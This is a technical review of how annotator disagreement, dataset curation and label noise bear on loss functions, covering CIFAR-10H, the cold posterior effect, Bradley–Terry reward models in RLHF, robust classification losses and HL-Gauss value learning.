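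### How much people disagree

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues built the CIFAR-10H data set for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). They asked 2,571 online workers to each label 200 images from the CIFAR-10 test set. After they dropped 14 workers who did badly on obvious images, they had 511,400 labels for 10,000 images, or about 51 per image.

The workers mostly agreed. Aitchison counted no dissenters for almost half of the images and at most two for more than three quarters. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that the original labels mostly capture the distribution of people's answers well. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes two exceptions, a deer that the annotators could not recognise and an easy picture of a frog that two people called a horse or a deer.

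Two stray votes out of 51 may just be slips, since the workers spent less than five seconds per image on average (15 minutes for 200 images). But they saw only photographs that had passed the original selection, so CIFAR-10H probably understates how much people would disagree about photographs in general.

ChaosNLI has the opposite bias. It concerns natural language inference, where people read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, does "a man is holding a guitar on a stage" imply "a musician is performing"? *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) collected 100 answers per item. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) counts 1,514 items from the SNLI data set and 1,599 from MNLI. The researchers picked these items because only three of the five original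 annotators had agreed with the majority label. A third part, with 1,532 items from a related task, had no such filter.

In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) measured disagreement by the entropy of the answers, which is zero when everyone agrees. The average was 0.59 for the SNLI and MNLI items and 0.24 for a subset of CIFAR-10H chosen to include more disputed images. They aimed for up to 200 images at each of ten levels of disagreement, but some levels had too few, so the subset contains only 1,103.

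A 3–2 split can happen by chance, so it doesn't prove that an item is ambiguous. If 90% of people would choose the same answer, five annotators will still split 3–2 in its favour about 7% of the time. Asking 100 people distinguishes these chance splits from real disagreement.

### What a vote does to a probability

If seven people in ten call the blurred photograph a cat, "cat" wins a vote of five people with probability 0.84 and a vote of 51 people with probability above 0.99. A network trained with cross-entropy on the voted labels of many such photographs will therefore learn a probability of 0.84 or more, depending on the size of the panel. This correctly estimates how a vote would turn out, but it overstates the chance that one person would say "cat".

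Peterson and colleagues also point out that the most popular label can represent the whole distribution only if every other class has probability zero.

Storing all the votes avoids the problem, and so does storing one vote picked at random. The loss for a soft label of 70% "cat" and 30% "not cat" is exactly the average loss over labels drawn in those proportions. Peterson and colleagues tested both options by further training several networks on CIFAR-10H. For one network, VGG, the cross-entropy against people's answers on held-out images was 0.34 with soft labels and 0.35 with single labels drawn from the human answers, compared with 0.54 after further training on the original CIFAR-10 labels. So cross-entropy can work well with one label per example, provided that a vote hasn't already removed the disagreement.

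The drawn labels still aren't fully independent. Each worker in CIFAR-10H labelled 200 images, so a worker who confuses deer with horses repeats that error across many labels.

### Keeping only the items on which everyone agrees

In Aitchison's model of curation, S people label an image independently, and the image enters the data set only if all of them choose the same class.

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and 80% of people would choose A for a certain kind of image. With S = 3, all three choose A with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and all three choose B with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The data set therefore keeps 52% of these images, and 0.512/0.520 = 98.5% of the labels it keeps are A. The odds of A over B rise from 4:1 to 4³:1, or 64:1.

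| People who would choose A | Labels A after a vote of five | Labels A after three must agree | Images kept when three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 68% | 77% | 28% |
| 70% | 84% | 93% | 37% |
| 80% | 94% | 98.5% | 52% |
| 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 73% |

Curation also changes the inputs, because it removes more of the ambiguous images than of the clear ones. This leaves a gap between the classes that did not exist in the original photographs.

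To get the likelihood, write p(y | x) for the network's probability that a single annotator gives label y. Since the annotators answer independently, the probability that all S of them choose y is

p(y | x) × p(y | x) × … × p(y | x) = p(y | x)^S

The negative logarithm of p(y | x)^S is −S log p(y | x), S times the usual cross-entropy loss. Each label in the data set therefore counts S times, once for each person who agreed on it.

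These powers don't add up to one over the classes, but here the missing probability belongs to the images that the annotators disagreed about:

probability of discarding x = 1 − (the sum of p(y | x)^S over the classes)

Aitchison rejects the alternative of dividing p(y | x)^S by the probability of agreement, because that probability also affects which images are in the data set. The fact that an image was kept is evidence, even without its label, that one of its class probabilities is close to 1.

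The complete likelihood needs the discarded images, which nobody has for CIFAR-10. Leaving them out changes the answer. Of 1,000 images in the 80% example, the data set keeps 512 with label A and 8 with label B, and loses 480. A fit to all three counts peaks at the correct probability, 0.8. A fit to the kept labels alone has the log-likelihood

3 × (512 log p + 8 log(1 − p))

and this peaks at 512/520 = 0.985. The factor of 3 has no effect on where the peak lies. It matters only when something else competes with the data, such as a weight penalty or a Bayesian prior.

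### The Bayesian posterior and its temperature

Maximum likelihood selects a single setting of the parameters. Bayesian methods start with a prior, a distribution that describes which settings are plausible before seeing any data, and multiply it by the likelihood:

posterior(θ) is proportional to likelihood(θ) × prior(θ)

A Bayesian neural network predicts by averaging the predictions of many parameter settings, with each setting weighted by its posterior probability.

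If a coin lands heads three times and tails once, and the prior treats all values of its heads probability θ between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, the posterior is proportional to θ³(1 − θ), with mean 0.67 and standard deviation 0.18. Raising a posterior to the power 1/T, where T is a temperature below 1, sharpens it. At T = 0.1 the coin's posterior becomes proportional to θ³⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰, the same as after 30 heads and 10 tails, with mean 0.74 and standard deviation 0.07.

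This is wrong for the coin because it treats four tosses as forty. If the prior and likelihood are correct, T = 1 gives the best predictions on average. Yet Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Bayesian neural networks often predict better at temperatures below 1, which is known as the cold posterior effect.

Some researchers sharpen the whole posterior, and others temper only the likelihood. With a Gaussian prior on the weights, sharpening the whole posterior is the same as tempering the likelihood and multiplying the prior's variance by T.

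Aitchison's explanation is that the usual likelihood is wrong for curated data. If each label represents S annotators who agreed, the likelihood should be raised to the power S, which corresponds to a temperature of about 1/S. The match isn't exact, because the usual set-up ignores the discarded images and because the test images were also curated.

### Aitchison's evidence

In simulations where the true model was known, T = 1 was best for uncurated data. When Aitchison added curation and followed the usual set-up, the best temperature fell roughly as 1/S.

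A more realistic test used Galaxy Zoo 2, in which about 50 volunteers classified the shape of each galaxy. Aitchison compared 12,500 galaxies chosen at random with a curated set of the 12,500 on which the volunteers agreed most, keeping the class proportions the same. Each group was split into 2,500 galaxies for training and 10,000 for testing. Lowering the temperature changed the test error by a factor of about three for the curated galaxies, but by only about 20% for the random ones. Because some effect remained without curation, Aitchison accepts that the effect has other causes too.

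Another experiment trained a network on the 10,000 images in CIFAR-10H. A low temperature helped a great deal when each image had only its original label, but much less when the network used all 50 or so labels per image. This agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence that curation is the cause. Using 50 labels makes the likelihood about 50 times stronger, which, as Aitchison notes, is very similar to lowering the temperature. We would therefore expect the same result if the network needed a stronger likelihood for any other reason.

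Aitchison also replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, and the cold posterior effect disappeared and then reversed. This suggests that the effect depends on how reliable the labels are, but it doesn't show that their reliability must come from curation.

### Rival explanations

Noci and colleagues tested curation against two other explanations, data augmentation and a bad prior. Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as shifted or mirrored ones. The usual likelihood doesn't describe these copies correctly, because they are neither the original data nor independent new examples.

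When Noci and colleagues switched off augmentation, the effect vanished on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both data sets are curated, so this result counts against Aitchison's theory. Izmailov and colleagues had also found that switching off augmentation was enough to remove the effect in Wenzel and colleagues' image experiment. But augmentation can't be the only cause, because Wenzel and colleagues had seen the effect in a film-review classifier trained without augmentation.

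Noci and colleagues then simulated curation. They trained a network to act as the annotators, drew S labels per image from its probabilities, and kept the images whose labels all matched. The cold posterior effect appeared only when they curated the test set as well as the training set. This fits the arithmetic above. The best prediction for an 80% image is 98.5% on a curated test set, so sharper predictions score better there, but they would be overconfident on an uncurated one.

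Noci and colleagues tested the prior by training on random subsets of SVHN. The likelihood has one factor per example, while the prior has the same weight however many examples there are, so a bad prior does more damage in a small data set. The effect appeared in the smaller subsets and was strongest in the smallest. Noci and colleagues take this as a strong indication that the prior is at fault. It isn't conclusive, because temperature matters less in large data sets whatever the cause. *Priors Matter* (van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan, 2025) cites a proof by McLatchie and colleagues that, under certain conditions, tempering has no influence on predictions when the sample is large. Still, if curation were the cause, the best temperature should be the same for every subset, and it varied.

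Van der Vaart and colleagues found the cold posterior effect in a setting with no annotators. They trained Bayesian networks to play simple video games by predicting future rewards. They used no curation or augmentation, but lower temperatures still improved play. Their model assumed Gaussian errors, but statistical tests showed that the errors in many of the games were not Gaussian. The trained weights also had heavier tails than the Gaussian prior. Curation therefore isn't necessary for a cold posterior effect, though a wrong noise model may still be part of the cause.

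The last explanation is that researchers can't compute the exact posterior of a large network, so a low temperature may correct an error in the approximation. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, prove that this can happen even if the prior and likelihood are correct. They study an approximation that gives each parameter its own Gaussian and ignores correlations between parameters.

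Suppose y = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ plus noise of variance 1, and each parameter has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. All 100 training examples have x₁ = x₂ = 1, so the data determine the sum θ₁ + θ₂ but contain no information about the difference. The table shows the variance of the prediction, excluding the noise in y.

| New input | Exact posterior | Independent Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | 0.010 | 0.020 |
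| x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1 | 2.0 | 0.020 |

For an input like the training data, the approximation gives twice the correct variance, and a temperature of about 0.5 would correct this by halving it. For the second, unfamiliar input, the approximate variance is already 100 times too small, and lowering the temperature would make it even smaller. Odgers and colleagues find that temperatures above 1 work better for such inputs.

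*Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) compares seven approximation methods and four types of prior on three image datasets, without augmentation. Methods based on independent Gaussians showed a strong cold posterior effect, while methods that train a group of networks and push them apart showed a weak one or almost none. Replacing the Gaussian prior with a heavier-tailed one made little difference, although all the priors tested were simple and had fixed widths.

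The labels were the same for every method, so curation alone can't explain why the effect was strong for some and weak for others. But the effect can also occur without approximation error. Adlam and colleagues had found it in a regression model whose posterior has an exact formula, when the model assumed more noise than the data contained. Curating labels is one way to create that mismatch. Aitchison's model soundly describes how curation changes the likelihood, but the cold posterior effect is therefore poor evidence that this has happened in a particular data set.

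### Comparing two answers

Much of the human data used to train chatbots consists of comparisons. A person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A network called a reward model learns to score answers in a way that predicts these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

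The usual loss for the reward model is cross-entropy, with the noise on the values. Let u(a) and u(b) be the values of the two answers. Add independent Gumbel noise to each, and suppose the person picks the answer with the higher total. By the result for softmax,

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

where d = u(a) − u(b). This is the Bradley–Terry model. The difference between two standard Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.81. We can therefore also say that the person judges d plus logistic noise, and picks a if the total is positive. The loss when the person picks a is

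−log P(a preferred to b) = log(1 + exp(−d))

A difference of 1 means that 73% of the choices should favour a, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

The Bradley–Terry model restricts the probabilities it can represent, unlike softmax over a fixed list of classes. If people prefer a to b at odds of 4 to 1, and b to c at the same odds, the model requires odds of 16 to 1 for a over c, because differences in value add up. Real preferences need not follow this rule, so the noise model can be wrong even if the network can represent any function.

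### What the reward model learns from people who disagree

The Bradley–Terry model treats all disagreement as noise around a single set of values. But annotators may want different things, and the data usually don't record who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls any such unrecorded influence hidden context. It could be the annotator's income, the instructions they received, or the day of the week.

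They prove that the reward model then ranks answers by their Borda count, the average probability that an answer wins against the alternatives. The result assumes unlimited data, a fully flexible model, and comparisons between pairs chosen uniformly at random.

Most of the proof follows from the slope of the loss. For one pair, the slope with respect to d is the model's probability that a wins minus the actual share of people who prefer a. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero over all of a's opponents. The model therefore gives each answer the right average win rate, even if it gets individual pairs wrong. An answer with a higher value has a higher average win rate in the model, so the order of the values matches the order of the Borda counts. Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large values, because an answer that always wins would otherwise have an infinite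 value. The ranking result still holds with this penalty.

For example, suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Pair | People who prefer the first answer | Fitted Bradley–Terry probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 42% |
| A and C | 60% | 78% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%. The reward model therefore puts B first, although most people prefer A to B and A to C. More data would not change this. If the annotators had compared only A and B, A would have come first, so the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers they saw.

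Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A comes first.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) traces the link between Bradley–Terry values and Borda counts back to the mathematician Zermelo. Earlier work assumed that the Bradley–Terry model had generated the choices, whereas Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to people who differ. The 2026 paper also notes that how much more often the chatbot gives an answer after training depends on both the answer's Borda count and how probable the answer was before training.

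### Strong and weak preferences

Unlike squared error, which finds the conditional mean, the reward model isn't guaranteed to learn each answer's average value over all annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it still ranks answers correctly by average value if the hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer and that distribution meets a mild condition. The ranking doesn't depend on the distribution's exact shape, which can be Gaussian instead of Gumbel. The ranking can be wrong when people disagree much more about some answers than about others.

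Their example is a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Suppose information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, is worth +10 to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the other 80%, who find it a slight nuisance. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should provide it. But users prefer an answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model gives it a value of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39 relative to that answer. The comparisons record how many users dislike the information, but not how much the others need it.

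Siththaranjan and colleagues show that this limit comes from the data, not just the loss. Changing +10 to +2 in the example would make the average value −0.4 without changing any annotator's choices. So no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone.

The Borda count can also be written as an average of ranks, where an answer's rank for each annotator is the share of alternatives it beats. An annotator who considers an answer vital can't raise its rank any higher than one who mildly likes it best. This hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of a few people with extreme views, so whether it's a fault depends on whose strong preferences are at stake.

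### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model should output a distribution of values for each answer. In one version this is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², and the probability that a wins is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ²(a) + σ²(b)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. A large variance for an answer suggests that annotators valued it very differently.

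They tested the method on a public data set from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. A reward model trained on all the comparisons gets no information about which question each person was answering. The researchers then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one.

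| Reward model | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian values, both, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian values, both, ranked by lowest 1% | 20.3% | 66.4% |

Learning the spread helped only when the researchers also changed how they ranked the answers. In the last row, they ranked each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution, which penalises answers that some annotators might have rated very badly. With the same kind of ranking, a version that assigns probabilities to a list of possible values instead of using a Gaussian reduced the rate to 13.4%. Both versions were about two percentage points less accurate on helpfulness than the ordinary model. Ranking cautiously suits this test, where the disputed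 answers are harmful, but it could make the Pell Grant problem worse, because that information is also disputed.

*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) calls this approach "marginalized" because it gives each answer a separate distribution and averages out the hidden context. The formula above therefore treats the values of a and b as independent, although the same person judges both. Suppose half the annotators love a joke and half hate it, and two answers tell the joke in slightly different words. Each answer has a wide marginal distribution, but nobody would love one and hate the other. The two marginal distributions are the same whether the same people like both answers or different people like each. A model needs the joint distribution to tell these cases apart, and that distribution is easier to learn if the data record which choices came from the same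 person.

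## How does a wrong noise model affect generalisation?

A network with a wrong noise model usually needs more data to predict equally well on new inputs. Suppose two instruments measure the same quantity, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 10. The plain average of the two readings has variance (1 + 100)/4 = 25.25. Weighting each reading in proportion to one over its variance reduces this to 1/(1 + 0.01) = 0.99. Both estimates are right on average, but the plain one is far worse than the first instrument alone, which has a variance of 1.

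In regression, making up for the same loss of accuracy takes more data. If half of n readings come from each instrument, the variance of the estimate is 50.5/n with equal weights and 1.98/n with the correct weights. Ordinary and weighted squared error both converge to the conditional mean as n grows, but ordinary squared error uses equal weights, so it needs about 25,500 readings to match the accuracy that weighted squared error achieves with 1,000. The ratio is the same for the slope of a line if both instruments cover the same inputs.

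### Fitting the loss to the noise

The shape of the noise matters too. Take a linear model whose errors are independent of the inputs, and write g for the slope of the loss as a function of the error e. The sandwich formula then says that the variance of the estimated coefficients is proportional to

V = (average of g(e)²) / (average of g′(e))²

For squared error, g(e) = e and V is the variance of the noise. Halving V halves the data needed for a given accuracy.

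Feng, Kao and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal convex M-estimation via score matching*, look for the convex loss with the smallest V. They want a convex loss because training a linear model with it can't stop at a false minimum. Without that restriction, the best loss is the negative log-density of the noise, which has slope g₀ = −p′/p, where p is the density. They therefore look for a g close to g₀, using a method called score matching, which measures the average of (g − g₀)². This seems to require knowing g₀, but integration by parts removes it:

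average of g × g₀ = −∫ g p′ = ∫ g′ p = average of g′

So the average of (g − g₀)² equals the average of g² − 2g′ plus a constant, and we can estimate the average of g² − 2g′ from a sample of errors. If we multiply g by a constant c, this average becomes c² × (average of g²) − 2c × (average of g′), and its lowest value over c is −1/V. Minimising the score-matching objective therefore also minimises V.

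A loss is convex if its slope never decreases. For Cauchy noise, the slope of the maximum-likelihood loss is g₀ = 2e/(1 + e²), which rises until e = 1 and then falls. The best slope that never decreases follows g₀ up to e = 0.43 and then stays at 0.72, the average of g₀ over all larger errors. The resulting loss looks much like Huber's. Its efficiency is 0.878, compared with 0.81 for absolute error, so it needs about 14% more data than maximum likelihood with the exact Cauchy density. Huber's loss with the best threshold is almost exactly as good, so the fitted loss is useful here mainly because it avoids having to choose a threshold.

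In practice the noise distribution is unknown, so Feng and colleagues first fit the line by a rough method and smooth the remaining errors into an estimated density. They then compute the best convex loss for that density and fit the line again using that loss. The table shows the squared error of their estimated coefficients, multiplied by 1,000, with 600 simulated examples.

| Noise | Squared error | Absolute error | Fitted convex loss | Best convex loss, noise known |
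|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 8.34 | 13.11 | 8.88 | 8.34 |
| Cauchy | 2,030,000 | 21.36 | 20.61 | 20.07 |
| Equal mix of Gaussians with σ = 1 and σ = 4 | 72.34 | 34.97 | 32.01 | 31.36 |
| Two narrow peaks at ±1.5 | 18.51 | 319.65 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Slightly smoothed exponential | 8.65 | 8.27 | 2.13 | 1.78 |

When the noise really is Gaussian, fitting the loss does 6% worse than using squared error. Squared error would need about 2.3 times as much data to match the fitted loss for the mix of two Gaussians, and about four times as much for the exponential noise. When the noise distribution has two narrow peaks, the best convex loss is flat between them and rises steeply outside them, which locates the line very precisely.

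These gains depend on the noise having the same distribution at every input. Exponential noise is skewed, so its mean and median differ, but they differ by the same amount everywhere, so changing the loss shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. If the skew varied with x, as it might for house prices, a fitted loss would generally estimate something other than the conditional mean.

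This idea has rarely been applied to neural networks. *Causal inference via implied interventions* (2025) describes a network trained by score matching to estimate the slope of a conditional log-density, and lists heavy-tailed errors among the cases the method suits. The network's output is that slope, whereas Feng and colleagues use the slope to build a loss for predicting y.

### Wrong labels and the best class

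Suppose there are k classes, and each label has a probability η of being replaced by one of the other classes, chosen at random. If a class has true probability p for some input, the probability of recording it is

(1 − η)p + η(1 − p)/(k − 1) = η/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × p

If k classes are mislabelled at the same rate η, and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the chance that an example is given a particular label rises with that class's true probability p as long as η is below (k − 1)/k. The most probable class is then also the most probable label. With ten classes the threshold is 90%. Even if 80% of the labels are wrong, a clear picture of a cat has a 20% chance of the label "cat" and an 8.9% chance of each other label. With unlimited data, a flexible network trained on cross-entropy would still choose "cat", but would give it a probability of only 0.2.

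The harm to accuracy therefore comes from limited data. Among ten similar cat pictures, only two on average would have the right label, and another label could easily be as common by chance. A large network can also memorise wrong labels and repeat them on new pictures that resemble the mislabelled ones.

This argument holds only if the replacements are uniform, and real mistakes often aren't. Suppose a kind of blurred photograph shows a cat 55% of the time and a fox 45% of the time, and annotators label a fifth of the cats as foxes. The labels are then 44% "cat" and 56% "fox", so training on more data would only make the network more likely to predict the wrong class.

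### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, call a loss symmetric if its values for all k possible labels add up to the same constant C, whatever the network predicts. If R is the average loss on clean labels, the average loss after uniform replacements is

(1 − η)R + (η/(k − 1)) × (C − R) = Cη/(k − 1) + (1 − ηk/(k − 1)) × R

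Below the same threshold, the network with the lowest average loss on noisy labels also has the lowest average loss on clean labels. This holds even when the networks are too simple to represent the true probabilities, a case the argument for cross-entropy doesn't cover.

Absolute error between the class probabilities and the one-hot label is 2(1 − p), where p is now the probability given to the recorded label. Its sum over all k possible labels is 2(k − 1) whatever the network predicts, so it is symmetric. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum depends on the prediction. With two classes, the sum is 1.39 if the network gives each class 0.5, and 4.62 if it gives one class 0.99.

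A symmetric loss can identify the more likely class but can't estimate its probability. With two classes, let L be the loss for "cat" and C − L the loss for "not cat", where C is constant. If a fraction a of people say "cat", the average loss is (2a − 1)L plus a term that doesn't depend on the prediction, so the best prediction is the same for a = 0.51 and a = 0.99.

Absolute error is also hard to train with, so Zhang and Sabuncu proposed a compromise in 2018, the generalised cross-entropy:

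(1 − p^q) / q, with q between 0 and 1

At q = 1, the loss is 1 − p, half the absolute error. As q approaches 0, p^q is approximately 1 + q log p, so the loss approaches −log p, the ordinary cross-entropy. The slope with respect to the logit of the recorded class has size p^q × (1 − p), which is p^q times that of cross-entropy.

| Probability of the recorded label | Cross-entropy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.4 | q = 1 |
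|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| 1/2,731 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

A larger q reduces the influence of labels to which the network assigns low probability, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise. But at the start of training, every label has a low probability. The last row shows this starting point for a classifier with 2,731 classes, which would barely begin to learn at q = 1. Generalised cross-entropy also exaggerates probabilities. For the blurred photograph that seven people in ten call a cat, the loss at q = 0.4 is lowest when the predicted probability of "cat" is 0.80, not 0.70.

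Another remedy is to include the replacements in the likelihood, so that the loss is minus the logarithm of the recorded probability in the formula above. With ten classes and η = 0.2, the loss on any one label is at most about 3.8, which also limits the influence of wrong labels, and the best p is still the true probability. This remedy requires a good estimate of η, and Ghosh and colleagues mention several methods that try to estimate such rates.

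### Robust losses in recent experiments

Shitara and Ochiai (2026), in *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise*, tested these losses on 83,399 videos of 2,731 signs. They replaced 0%, 10% or 20% of the training labels at random and tested on people who did not appear in training. They used generalised cross-entropy and symmetric cross-entropy. With their settings, symmetric cross-entropy amounts to 0.1 times ordinary cross-entropy plus 4(1 − p).

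With 20% wrong labels, the ST-GCN network averaged 36.2% accuracy with cross-entropy, 46.2% with generalised cross-entropy and 44.8% with symmetric cross-entropy. The last two losses are designed to be robust to wrong labels. Across three networks, they raised accuracy by 2.9 to 10.0 points over cross-entropy at this noise rate, but lowered it by up to 2.5 points when the labels were clean.

The gains are less dependable than the averages suggest. The standard deviation between runs was 2 to 11 times that of cross-entropy, and two runs of symmetric cross-entropy with identical settings could differ by up to 9.4 points. Shitara and Ochiai ran the other two networks only once per condition. One of them scored slightly higher with 20% wrong labels than with 10%, using generalised cross-entropy with a different q. The best q also depended on the network. A q of 0.4, chosen on ST-GCN, did worse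 than cross-entropy on another network's validation data, so Shitara and Ochiai replaced it with 0.1.

A second experiment shows that a robust loss can appear to help partly because its slopes are much smaller than those of cross-entropy. To recognise signs in continuous video, Shitara and Ochiai added a classifier that labelled every frame, and trained it on rough labels made by spreading the known sequence of signs evenly over time. The robust losses lowered the word error rate by 1.7 to 3.2 points compared with cross-entropy, but the advantage fell to between 0.4 and 0.9 points once the initial slopes were equal. Reducing the weight of ordinary cross-entropy was enough to beat the system without the extra classifier.

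Shitara and Ochiai also cite work by Staats and colleagues in which robust losses that had succeeded with 10 or 100 classes largely failed to learn with 1,000. Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, trace such failures to the softmax, which makes generalised cross-entropy non-convex in the network's scores. They replace the softmax with a function that depends on q and approaches the softmax as q approaches 0. This makes the problem convex in the scores. In their experiments, it gave strong accuracy and faster training, especially with noisy labels.

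The difficulty with absolute error isn't confined to noisy labels. Osband (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, finds that training a classifier to maximise the average probability of the correct label, which means minimising 1 − p, does worse than cross-entropy even when that same average is the final score. Osband's explanation starts from the log-odds s of the correct label. The error is 1 − p = 1/(1 + exp(s)). If s rose at a constant speed forever, the total error along the way would be

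log(1 + exp(−s)) = −log p

which is the cross-entropy. Minimising 1 − p considers only the immediate gain, while cross-entropy also counts the learning that a step makes possible later.

Osband's "horizon loss" subtracts the part of cross-entropy that the network won't have time to reduce. If s is the log-odds the network gives a label, and s can rise by only h more before training ends, the loss is log(1 + exp(−s)) − log(1 + exp(−s − h)). For a label with s = −5, the slope of cross-entropy has magnitude 0.99. With h = 2, the slope of the horizon loss has magnitude 0.04, because the network has too little time left to learn this label. Many of the labels that remain so improbable late in training are likely to be wrong. On ImageNet, three networks trained at a constant learning rate were more accurate with the horizon loss than with cross-entropy, and the gain grew with the amount of label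 noise.

### Does the noise model predict which loss wins?

Two large sets of experiments found that using squared error for classes and cross-entropy for numbers often works as well as the reverse, or better. Someone who chose a loss by its noise model would use cross-entropy for classes and would probably start with squared error for numbers.

On classification tasks, Hui and Belkin found that squared error did as well as or better than cross-entropy in 12 of 14 text tasks and 7 of 8 speech tasks, averaged over five runs. Its results also varied less between runs in 21 of the 28 tasks in the study.

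Hui and Belkin's results on ImageNet are a more direct test, because two networks learned from the same labels. ResNet-50 reached 76.2% accuracy with squared error and 76.1% with cross-entropy, while EfficientNet reached 74.6% and 77.0%. The label noise was identical, so it can't explain why the choice of loss mattered for only one network. Hui and Belkin also needed to adjust squared error for the 1,000 classes. They changed the target for the right class from 1 to 30 and multiplied that part of the loss by 15, which sped up training but has no obvious interpretation as a belief about noise.

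For networks that predict numbers, the main evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Many agents use a value function, a network that predicts the total future reward after each possible action, with later rewards counting for less. The network is usually trained with squared error. Its target for an action is the reward the action brought plus the discounted value of the best next action, as estimated by a slightly older copy of the network.

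*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) replaces regression with classification. It divides the range of possible values into bins, and a softmax gives each bin a probability. The prediction is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. In the best version, HL-Gauss, the training target is a Gaussian centred on the numerical target, and each bin gets the share of the Gaussian that falls inside it. For example, with bins of width 1 centred on whole numbers, a numerical target of 3.3 and the paper's usual σ of 0.75 bin widths, the bins at 2, 3, 4 and 5 get 13%, 46%, 34% and 5%.

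Farebrother and colleagues report the following gains over squared error:

- about 30% on 20 Atari games, with networks that combine several parallel "expert" layers
- 1.8 to 2.1 times the score when one network played many games or variants of a game
- 40% on the word game Wordle
- 67% on simulated robot manipulation.

They also report a 70% improvement in chess, but the chess experiment compared HL-Gauss with another classification loss and left out squared error.

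### Why classification can help with regression

A better noise model does not obviously explain any advantage of cross-entropy over squared error. Suppose an agent sees the same situation many times, with a different target each time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the bin probabilities equal the average of the target distributions. Apart from small rounding errors, the mean of that averaged distribution is the average of the numerical targets, which is also the prediction that minimises squared error. In addition, the designers choose the width of the Gaussian in HL-Gauss to smooth the targets, not to estimate the noise in the rewards.

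Like HL-Gauss, the older method C51 uses cross-entropy over bins, but it tries to learn the actual distribution of future rewards. HL-Gauss learns only the mean, yet it did better in experiments across 60 Atari games. A version that splits each target between just the two nearest bins did worse than squared error, so cross-entropy alone doesn't guarantee a gain.

Noise seems to play some part. When Farebrother and colleagues added random amounts to the recorded rewards, HL-Gauss lost performance more slowly than squared error. When they removed a rule that makes the games repeat the previous action 25% of the time, the two losses performed about equally according to the paper's text, but a figure caption gives the opposite result.

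Moving targets may matter more than noise. The targets change during training because they depend on the agent's current estimate of the best next action. When Farebrother and colleagues instead used the next action recorded in the data, which keeps the policy fixed, most of HL-Gauss's advantage disappeared. The rewards and transitions were as random as before, so this result counts against noise as the main cause.

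*XQC* (2025) offers an explanation based on optimisation. The gradient of squared error has no upper limit, so as an agent improves and its rewards grow, the training steps can grow too. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits has a length of at most √2. *XQC* also proves, under certain assumptions, that cross-entropy limits the ratio between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss, while squared error doesn't. When this ratio is large, a step small enough for the direction of largest curvature makes almost no progress in the direction of smallest curvature.

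Limited slopes can't be the whole explanation. Farebrother and colleagues also trained the softmax over bins with squared error, which limits the predicted values and the slopes, but they saw no improvement. The curvature result is harder to rule out as an explanation.

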